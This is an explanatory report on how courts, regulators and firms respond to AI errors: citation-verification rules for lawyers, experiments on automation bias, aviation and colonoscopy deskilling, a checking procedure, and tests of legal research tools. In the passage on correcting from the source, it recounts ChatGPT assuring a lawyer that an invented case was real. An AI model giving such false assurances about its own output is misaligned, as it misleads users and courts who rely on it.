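Other courts have written similar rules, some citing the errors that prompted them. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas revised its AI rule after seeing more and more filings containing unchecked AI work (Snell & Wilmer, *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, 2025). In June 2026 Connecticut's judges began requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to verify citations and evidence that AI produces (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). New York's rule requires people who use AI to understand its limitations and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings (Black, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, 2026).

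The wording of the promise varies, which affects who breaks it. In Florida, signers vouch for a document's "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new promise about citations has no such qualification. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses a false case has therefore made an untrue representation, although a court would presumably be lenient.

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), dated 26 June, would have the signer of a filing represent that they have reviewed it and "verified its accuracy", including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court gives the improper use of AI as its main reason for this wording. It expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but had issued no final order by 1 December, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every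 Time* (2026).

Baker Botts, a law firm, also criticises the Texas wording as narrow because it doesn't cover whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. The gap may be smaller than the firm suggests, because a holding is what a court decided, and a brief that cites a real case for a decision the court never made would seem to break the promise. The Texas court excludes only disputes about how to interpret or apply a real authority.

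The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has adopted the most demanding of these rules for the filings it receives. From 1 January 2027, under its Rule 46.5, anyone who signs a filing certifies that a human has independently verified that each authority exists, that citations and quotations are accurate, and that each authority supports its proposition. Baker Botts compared the rule with the draft published in September and found that the court had widened it from filings that use AI to all filings. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, which was true only of the draft.

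Since 1 September 2026, Ontario has required lawyers who file a factum (the written legal argument in a Canadian case) to separately sign a statement that every authority is genuine and stands for what the factum claims, according to Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules*. Expert witnesses must now also certify the authorities, documents and quotations they use.

### California's statute and its State Bar's proposal

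California's Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require lawyers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify its output, correct any errors, and tell the court that they used it. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, no filing may contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally verified", whether it came from a chatbot, a colleague or an old brief.

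The word "personally" in California's law could make compliance expensive. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) suggests that the responsible attorney probably can't rely solely on someone else's check. The Tenth Circuit requires only that a human did the checking, so a junior lawyer could do it. Under California's law, the lead lawyer in the Chicago housing case would have had to check all 58 cases in the motion himself, or let another lawyer who had done so take responsibility for the filing.

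According to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026), the statute bars an opponent from filing a motion for sanctions over an unverified citation if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the document within 21 days, and the court can't use this provision to penalise a client who has a lawyer.

In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider turning its informal AI guidance into professional rules. The State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites continuing examples of hallucinated legal authorities as a reason for acting. The proposal would add a comment to Rule 3.3, on honesty towards courts, stating that lawyers have an "obligation to verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities".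 The second public consultation closed on 6 August 2026, and the state's Supreme Court must approve any change.

A comment explains a rule and is weaker than the rule. Under California's rules, comments are not a basis for discipline. Rule 3.3 also forbids lawyers to "knowingly" misquote authorities, and it isn't clear how far a comment can extend that ban to a lawyer who didn't check them.

The State Bar also narrowed its plans after the first consultation. The original draft, described in LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to verify any AI output they used for a client. Under the revised comment on competence, lawyers are expected to use professional judgment about AI in general and to verify only the authorities they cite. This includes citations in letters to clients and other parties, which most court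 rules don't cover. The fake cases in the dog custody dispute first appeared in a letter between lawyers.

California has also regulated its courts, which can make the same mistake. In July 2025 the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted Rule 10.430. Each court had until mid-December to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it. A policy must require court staff, and judges doing administrative work, to take "reasonable steps" to check and correct AI output. A separate standard, 10.80, covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. The new statute requires the council to review that standard but sets no deadline.

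### Disclosing AI use or checking the output

These instruments combine a disclosure duty with a verification duty. Lawyers must declare that they used AI, whether or not they checked the output, and the person who signs the work must check it against the original sources.

Disclosing AI use takes only one sentence. Snell & Wilmer mention a federal district court in Texas that requires it on the first page of a brief. Judges and opponents can use the declaration to see where errors are more likely, which helps when they don't have time to check everything. But it becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI, because if half of all briefs carry the declaration, a clerk who checks only those still has to check half the briefs.

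Courts also have to decide what counts as using AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten one paragraph has arguably used it for the whole document, and generative features are now built into legal databases and word processors. A cautious lawyer may put the same declaration on every filing, which would make it uninformative.

A dishonest lawyer can simply not mention using AI, because a false citation doesn't prove that a machine wrote it. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* denied using AI and blamed an older brief. In *Kapahi Real Estate*, an Ontario case, a lawyer made a similar denial about a factum with seven fake quotations from real cases, and the court didn't accept it. Signers can also make a false declaration honestly if they don't know that a colleague used AI. The lead lawyer in the Chicago case said he didn't know.

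The chief justice of Florida's Supreme Court barred local courts from requiring disclosure of AI use, because the new rule on citations makes it unnecessary. The Texas court reasoned similarly that accuracy matters however a lawyer prepared the filing, so its rule doesn't mention AI.

Verification is a much bigger burden, since it can take hours for a single brief, and lawyers who never use AI must do it too. It is even harder for self-represented litigants, whom the Florida, Texas and Connecticut rules also cover. They can often find out for free whether a case exists, but judging whether it supports an argument takes legal knowledge that many of them lack.

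Verification is also easy to evade, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer opened the cases. Others find out that the signer skipped this step only when a citation turns out to be false.

The judges who have resisted AI rules mostly consider them redundant. In *Park v. Kim*, the Second Circuit wrote that a lawyer doesn't need a special rule to know that filings must be accurate. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate on which lawyers would declare either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea the next year and reminded lawyers of their existing duties.

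### A lawyer who discloses and doesn't check

Suppose a lawyer has a chatbot write a brief with 58 citations, discloses the chatbot's use on the first page, and reads the whole brief but opens none of the cited cases. The table shows the result under each rule if it applied to this lawyer. The last two columns cover only the duty in that row, since Rule 11 and similar rules would still apply.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | If all 58 citations happen to be right | If one case doesn't exist |
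|---|---|---|---|
| First-page disclosure | in force in one Texas federal district | complies | complies |
| Florida: authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | in force since 15 June | complies | breach |
| Texas: signer "verified its accuracy" | proposed | breach | breach |
| Tenth Circuit: a human verified every authority | from 1 January 2027 | breach | breach |
| California: disclosure and personal verification | from 1 January 2027 | breach of verification | breach of verification |

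If lawyers only have to disclose that they used AI, they can comply with the rule and still give the judge a brief that nobody has checked. Someone else then has to check it, and an opponent who responds to the disclosure with a quick spot check will probably miss a single false case.

A second lawyer might use the same chatbot, look up every case and correct the mistakes, but forget the declaration. That lawyer would break the disclosure rule even though the brief is sound, which is a poor result for a rule meant to keep false law out of court.

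A careless lawyer breaks Florida's rule only if a citation is wrong, so the outcome depends on luck. The same carelessness would break the Texas and Tenth Circuit rules even if every citation were correct, although a court is unlikely to discover it unless it finds an error. The wording of these rules is then more useful, because a judge who suspects that a statement that someone "verified" the citations is false can ask who did it, when, and in which database, and can ask to see the search history. The judge doesn't have to weigh whether carelessness amounted to bad faith.

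Disclosure adds a modest benefit when a court also requires verification, as California will, because the judge then knows which lawyers to question about their checks. But the benefit depends on lawyers being honest about the AI use they have most reason to hide.

### What warnings do to people's behaviour

A declaration on a brief is like the notice under a chatbot's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. Readers learn from either one that an error is possible, but not where to look. Researchers have tested such warnings on people who use AI tools, but not on judges reading briefs.

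*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to AI tools that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

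They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. The evidence comes mainly from three experiments:

- In a randomised trial, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic problems and advice from ChatGPT. The standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how far the students took its advice.
- Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation it had written. People trusted AI less in general, but the false claims still influenced their reasoning.
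- Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from the American law school entrance test and on estimating quantities in images. A permanent disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

The pattern suggests that a warning can make people more sceptical without making them check, but few of the studies observed both. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, while six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. In most cases, researchers saw whether people accepted a wrong answer and had to infer what happened before that. Only the experiment by Spearing and colleagues clearly shows doubt rising while behaviour stays much the same, and it concerned belief in misinformation, not a task at work.

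More specific help seems to work better. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, which make checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, those people caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

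For a law firm, this would mean telling staff that a tool attributes invented quotations to real cases, which is more useful than telling them only that it makes mistakes. But specific knowledge isn't always enough, as Paul Wilkins's unread second draft in Louisiana shows.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to court rules, because no participant risked a fine or the loss of a licence. A rule backed by sanctions may change behaviour where a short notice doesn't. The experiments are better evidence against relying on disclosure, which depends on readers acting on a general doubt by checking the output.

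### What medical bodies ask of clinicians

Medicine has produced plenty of guidance on AI, but it is much less closely tied to known errors. The American Medical Association (AMA), which has no power over doctors' licences, adopted its first policy on AI in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Its policies call for human oversight and openness about how AI affects care. They also argue that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know and reduce a system's risks, which may well be the developer, an approach courts have not taken with lawyers.

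Regulators have kept responsibility with the clinician. Under 2024 guidance from the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (AHPRA), practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever tool they use, should understand the tool well enough to use it safely, and should tell patients about it. They need consent to use tools that record consultations, and must check the notes those tools write. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, applies its general professional standards to AI, so doctors remain answerable for decisions they make with AI's help.

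The AMA wrote its first policy in anticipation of problems, and the regulators were mainly responding to the spread of new tools, such as software that writes up consultations. None of this guidance appears to stem from a specific case in which a doctor harmed a patient by accepting a false output. This may be partly because a bad clinical suggestion is harder to identify than an invented court case. There is no opposing doctor with a motive to expose it, the records are confidential, and a patient may get worse for many reasons.

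The medical bodies wrote their guidance early enough to address consent and privacy before a scandal forced them to. But the guidance is less specific about what checking involves. A lawyer in the Tenth Circuit knows to open each cited case and compare it with the brief. A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis usually has no single document that would show whether it is right, so a regulator may only be able to say "use your judgment". Consultation notes are an exception, because the doctor was there and can compare them with what the patient said.

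### Whether restating a duty changes anything

Many lawyers think the new legal rules are unnecessary. Lucian Pera, an ethics lawyer in Memphis, says in ABA Journal's *Best judgment* that the consensus among his colleagues is that the existing rules "are just fine, thank you very much". Rule 11 already required lawyers to read the cases they cited, and a lawyer who ignored it may well ignore a newer rule. eDiscovery Today's *States Are Requiring Lawyers to Verify AI Outputs* (2026) also doubts that verification rules will eliminate hallucinated citations.

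The new rules are also easy to overlook, because most of them attach the promise to a signature that lawyers already give. If the Texas or Tenth Circuit rule had applied in the Chicago case, the lead lawyer would have made a false promise without having to think about it, because the template already included his electronic signature. Ontario at least requires a separate signed statement, though a busy lawyer can sign that without thinking too.

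Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* says that the State Bar's comments create no new duties but are useful because they make implicit duties explicit. This could help people who don't know what checking involves, such as a self-represented litigant who has never heard of Rule 11. By late 2026, few lawyers can have been unaware that chatbots invent cases, so an explicit rule probably helps people without lawyers more, provided that courts show it to them before they file.

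Some rules that seem to restate existing law also change it. The current Texas rule penalises a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. A lawyer who carelessly cites an invented case may have done neither. The proposed rule would let a judge penalise a lawyer for a false promise of verification alone, but would require the penalty to be proportionate. California's requirement that lawyers check personally goes further than Rule 11, which sometimes lets a lawyer reasonably rely on a colleague's research.

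A written rule can also help people inside a firm who want more time for checking. The State Bar's proposals include a comment that managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI. A junior lawyer who asks to delay a filing until someone has opened every cited case has a better argument if a court rule requires that check, particularly if the partner in charge would have to promise that it was done.

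## Changing training and daily working procedures

A court rule can require lawyers to check every citation, but a firm still has to decide who does the checking, make time for it, and make sure the checker can tell a sound argument from a bad one. Airlines have worked on a similar problem for decades. Automation has helped make flying safer, but pilots who seldom fly by hand may lose skills they need when the automation fails or they misunderstand it. Researchers call this deskilling, which means losing an ability by letting a machine do the task.

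### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pilots were relying on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to hold their speed, and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. By the time they tried to climb away, they were below 100 feet. The NTSB's acting chairman said that they had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", the aviation news outlet AIN (2014) reported.

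The pilot at the controls was experienced, but NTSB staff concluded that he "lacked critical flying skills". Outside a simulator, he had never before flown a visual approach without the radio beam that shows pilots the correct angle of descent. According to NTSB slides on the crash, Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible. Its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet.

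More practice at flying by hand would have addressed only part of this. The NTSB also blamed poor descriptions of the automation in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, weak supervision by the instructor on board, and fatigue. It issued 27 recommendations, of which 15 went to the FAA, America's aviation regulator, and only four to Asiana. In one of the four, the board asked Asiana to change its automation policy to allow more manual flight, both in training and on ordinary passenger flights (NTSB, 2014). The board can't enforce its recommendations, so it asked Asiana to reply within 90 days. By contrast, a judge who sanctions a lawyer for citing a case invented by a chatbot rarely addresses the company that made the chatbot.

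### Twelve years of advice to airlines

Before the crash, the FAA's analysts had already found that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert the FAA issued that January, encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to practise, for example when the workload was low. In November 2013 the agency published a rule requiring airlines to have pilots fly certain manoeuvres by hand in simulators, and gave them until 2019 to comply.

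Three years after the alert, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not found out whether airlines had increased manual flying (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use*, 2016). Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis had confirmed the figure. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and found that only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

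Two of the nine airlines discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, a policy that seemed to follow the FAA's advice. But its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy led to almost no manual flying.

The auditors found similar gaps in training. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who tests others for the FAA said most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, because it reduces the chance of a mistake. The FAA replied that its 2013 rule already required more manual flying. The auditors left their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough.

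The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, a more detailed alert issued in May 2017, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and to leave the decision on each flight to the captain. It advised against blanket rules such as "never at night". It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. In October 2020 the FAA gave notice of a survey asking managers how airlines had put this advice into practice. Managers can report a change of policy more reliably than they can report how often pilots switch off the autopilot.

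The FAA's fullest advice is *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that covers manual flying, automation and monitoring together. It recommends that airlines check their policies against flight data and feedback from training. It also recommends surprising pilots in the simulator, since they may do well on a familiar exercise without having the underlying skill. One of its examples is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

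European regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) observed in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA thought the FAA's circular allowed for extensive manual flying on normal flights, and wanted airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. It decided that the concern did not justify a mandatory directive.

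| Date | Document | What an airline should do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | FAA alert | Give pilots suitable chances to fly by hand | No |
| November 2013 | FAA training rule | Have pilots fly certain manoeuvres by hand in simulators | Yes, from 2019 |
| July 2014 | NTSB letter to Asiana | Change its policy to allow more manual flight | No |
| May 2017 | FAA alert | Encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand; assess manual skills in all training | No |
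| November 2022 | FAA circular | Identify occasions for manual flying; test the policy against data | No |
| June 2025 | EASA bulletin | Describe in its manual when pilots may fly by hand; monitor how precisely they do it | No |

The only binding item in the table applies to simulators. Airlines decide how much practice to allow on passenger flights, where pilots spend most of their time.

### How much pilots fly by hand

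Airline pilots fly by hand for only a few minutes on most flights, according to the available figures. *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* (Barry, 2018) examined a year of recordings from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights averaging just under 72 minutes. On 95% of the flights, the pilots flew by hand for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds, or about a tenth of an average flight. On nearly 80%, they did so for about four minutes. *Manual Flight Operations* (RASG-PA, 2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, gives an average of under five minutes at three large airlines.

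None of these figures compares the same airlines before and after the FAA's alerts, so they can't be used to answer the question the auditors raised in 2016. Many airlines may not know the answer either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers), in which 30% said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand.

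There is better evidence that practice matters. RASG-PA cites an experiment in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated approach using basic instruments. Pilots of smaller aircraft, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Among long-haul pilots with more than 2,000 or 3,000 flight hours, recent practice seemed to matter more than total hours. Lost skill may also return quickly. The advisory quotes a master's thesis which reports that pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice.

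Pilots are poor judges of their own skill, though. The auditors describe a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Meeting the FAA's standard required a score of four out of five, but the pilots' averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.2.

Safety monitoring can discourage pilots from practising manual flying. Airlines analyse flight recordings for unusual speeds, descents and other deviations, which are more likely when a pilot flies by hand. According to Halldale, some pilots avoid practising because they don't want to appear in the data as "the bad guys", and less experienced pilots practise least. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation from pilots who are practising, while EASA wants airlines to watch these deviations closely. An airline can do both if it uses the data to adjust training,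 but pilots have to believe that it won't use the data against them, just as they have to trust NASA's confidential scheme before they report a mistake.

Manual flying also has disadvantages. Barry points out that an autopilot frees pilots to watch navigation and other traffic, and that each more automated generation of aircraft has been safer than the last. Flying by hand on a quiet approach in good weather makes sense as practice for emergencies, but switching off the autopilot all the time would be a bad idea.

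### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from Poland. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, doctors used it for only some examinations.

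The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

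The study was observational, and other things may have changed along with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary published with the study, still considered the result a reason to temper enthusiasm for adopting such tools quickly.

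Another figure from the study supports Osmani's doubt. When doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found unaided in the first period. In randomised trials, such software has generally raised detection. Either the doctors' own skill fell by more than the software could make up for, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, lowered both rates. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

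Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and looked less carefully when it was off. Such a habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could distinguish the two by withdrawing the software for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

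### Should doctors practise without AI?

Ong and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and aviation experts that includes members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, cite the Polish result as a possible sign of dependency and argue that medicine should copy aviation's methods. They propose that clinicians:

- do a minimum amount of work without AI, and have their results measured;
- train in simulations in which the AI fails;
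- face unannounced "surprise breaks" from tools that have become routine.

Another suggestion is to keep AI away from trainees until they are competent in basic clinical skills, because someone who has always had the tool may never learn them.

Their strongest point is that a hospital can't detect deskilling if it has never recorded how well its doctors perform alone. Hospitals seldom test qualified clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, outside a few programmes such as Britain's screening for diabetic eye disease. Airlines in the European Union must give pilots 48 hours in simulators every three years, but most doctors face no similar requirement after their specialist exams.

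Ong and colleagues also suggest proficiency quotas, whereas the FAA advises against setting quotas without scientific evidence. Aviation has mostly not adopted such quotas, and its regulators don't know whether their less strict advice has changed how much pilots practise. A hospital can measure whether staff meet a quota, but a quota can also lead people to do the easiest cases unaided at the end of the month just to meet it.

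Pilots can choose a calm day to practise without automation, but doctors can't tell in advance which patient has a growth that only AI would catch, so working without it may harm that patient. Doctors can instead examine stored images or recordings unaided and compare their findings with the known results. They can also examine a patient without AI, record their findings, and then repeat the examination with it, although this takes longer.

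The comparison with aviation is even weaker for generative AI. Ong and colleagues note that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and standard alerts when something goes wrong. A chatbot gives no such alert when it invents a case. Lawyers therefore benefit more from practising how to notice a failure than how to take over after one. A junior lawyer who has never read a long judgment unaided may be able to check that a cited case exists, but not whether it supports the argument.

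### Experiments on reducing automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Mosier and Burdick, reports one of the earliest experiments on whether people can resist automation bias. Students carried out a simulated flying task with reliable gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students using only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

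In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the team then tried to reduce these errors by telling some students beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors than students held accountable for other parts of the task, such as speed. This suggests that a manager who asks only whether the brief is ready on time may get briefs with false citations.

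Making professionals accountable had less effect. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may also have been more careful in other ways. Lawyers already sign documents under threat of sanctions, so another reminder that they are accountable may add little.

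In Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), participants whose training warned them specifically about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid, but missed just as many events that it failed to flag. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. A missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but it may still reduce it.

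People may check an aid's outputs more carefully if they have experienced its failures in training than if they have only been told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some engineering students encounter wrong diagnoses from an aid during training, and only told others that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though the researchers thought such training might not be enough to prevent complacency altogether. A law firm could similarly have new staff look up the citations in a practice brief that contains several fakes.

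Newer experiments have tested designs that make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people an AI's advice on making meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice at once with an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which makes those designs harder for a company to keep using.

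Another drawback of deciding first is that people may reject the AI's correct findings as well as its wrong ones. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with them less often, whether the findings were right or wrong. This drawback matters less when checking written work, because the checker can open the source to settle a disagreement.

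A recent trial gives little reason to rely on training alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups, and both diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the other, a difference of about 14 points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but it does show that doctors who had taken it still followed bad advice.

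### A procedure for checking AI-assisted writing

These results favour a procedure that doesn't depend on the reader becoming suspicious. The procedure below suits a legal brief, a consulting report or an article. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but almost every step covers a point where a known case went wrong.

1. *List the claims.* When the draft is complete, a checker who didn't write it lists every citation, quotation, figure and factual statement that a reader might rely on. The usual failure is to list only the footnotes. The football match that West Midlands Police invented was a plain statement of fact. Someone working alone can make the list the next day, working backwards from the last page, so as not to be carried along by the argument.

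2. *Freeze the text.* The drafter stops editing before the check begins. Any sentence that changes afterwards goes back on the list. Deloitte's staff were still using AI on their Australian report shortly before delivering it, when changes are easy to overlook. Freezing the text also requires a realistic timetable. If the check takes one person five hours, a brief due at 5 p.m. has to be final by noon, even if the checker finds nothing to fix.

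3. *Open the original.* The checker finds the judgment in a court or legal database, the article on the publisher's site, or the figure in the agency's own data. A chatbot's summary doesn't count, and nor does an AI-written answer at the top of a search page. For the citations that matter most, the checker reads the source first and notes what it establishes before rereading the draft's claim about it.

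4. *Compare three things.* The source has to exist, any quoted words have to match, and the passage has to support the claim. Checkers in a hurry tend to stop once they know that the source exists, which would have cleared Paul Wilkins's brief in Louisiana.

5. *Correct from the source.* The checker copies the right words from the open document, or removes the claim and tells the drafter. Wilkins instead left the corrections to Claude and believed that the result was accurate, according to The Straits Times. But a chatbot that doesn't have the opinion in front of it can only produce another plausible sentence, and asking it whether a case is real has the same weakness. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT exactly that about an invented case, and it assured him that the case was real. A program that looks citations up in a database can help to find errors, but a person still has to read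 the passage.

6. *Sign last.* The person who signs goes through the completed record, opens the sources for the main arguments, and refuses to sign if any line is blank. A signature already in the template, as in the Chicago housing case, defeats this step. In California, the responsible attorney will have to do the full check as well.

A tick beside each item is a poor record, because people can tick boxes without opening anything. It is better to note where the passage is and what it contains. An illustrative record might look like this:

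| Claim in the draft | Source opened | What the checker found | Action | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation on page 4, "the policy of the rule" | Judgment on the court's website, page 7 | "the purpose of the rule" | Copied the judge's words | A.B., 3 March, 10.15 |
| Case cited on page 6 | Legal database, searched by name and number | No such case | Removed the case and returned the paragraph to the drafter | A.B., 3 March, 10.25 |
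| Figure on page 9 | Agency's annual report, page 31 | Same figure, but for the previous year | Corrected the year | C.D., 3 March, 10.40 |

The firm keeps the record with the final document so that it can answer a judge or client who asks what happened. It can also review the records every few months to see which tools and tasks produce the most errors, and use real examples in training. But if managers use the records to rank drafters, people will fix errors without recording them, just as pilots avoid flying by hand when they fear what will appear in the flight data.

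## Changing technical standards and the tools

A firm that keeps such records may find that one tool causes most of its errors. It can stop using the tool, as West Midlands Police did with Copilot, but only the developer can change what the tool produces and how it presents the result. Judges and bar associations can discipline lawyers but not developers, so pressure to change the product comes mostly from customers, researchers, standards bodies and safety regulators.

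Guidance on managing AI risk has focused more on building products carefully than on changing them after they fail. In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues sorted the responses described in thousands of news articles about AI incidents. They started with a list of safeguards that other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks, but had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions, such as limiting a system or one of its features.

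### Testing legal research tools

Legal publishers tried early on to make products that would not invent cases. Their main method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then work from the text of a judgment and rely less on its training data. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, claimed that its assistant did not make up facts.

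Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

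An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or cited nothing.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

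All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. But their errors were often harder to spot than an invented case. Westlaw's tool answered that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI described a California ruling on car searches as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overturned it.

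The causes of hallucinations differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, while 61% of Westlaw's involved a reasoning error, often after the tool had retrieved relevant documents. Better search would have helped Lexis more than Westlaw. The researchers also found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software was hiding citations to cases Westlaw had marked as bad law, which would remove the link a lawyer needs to discover the problem.

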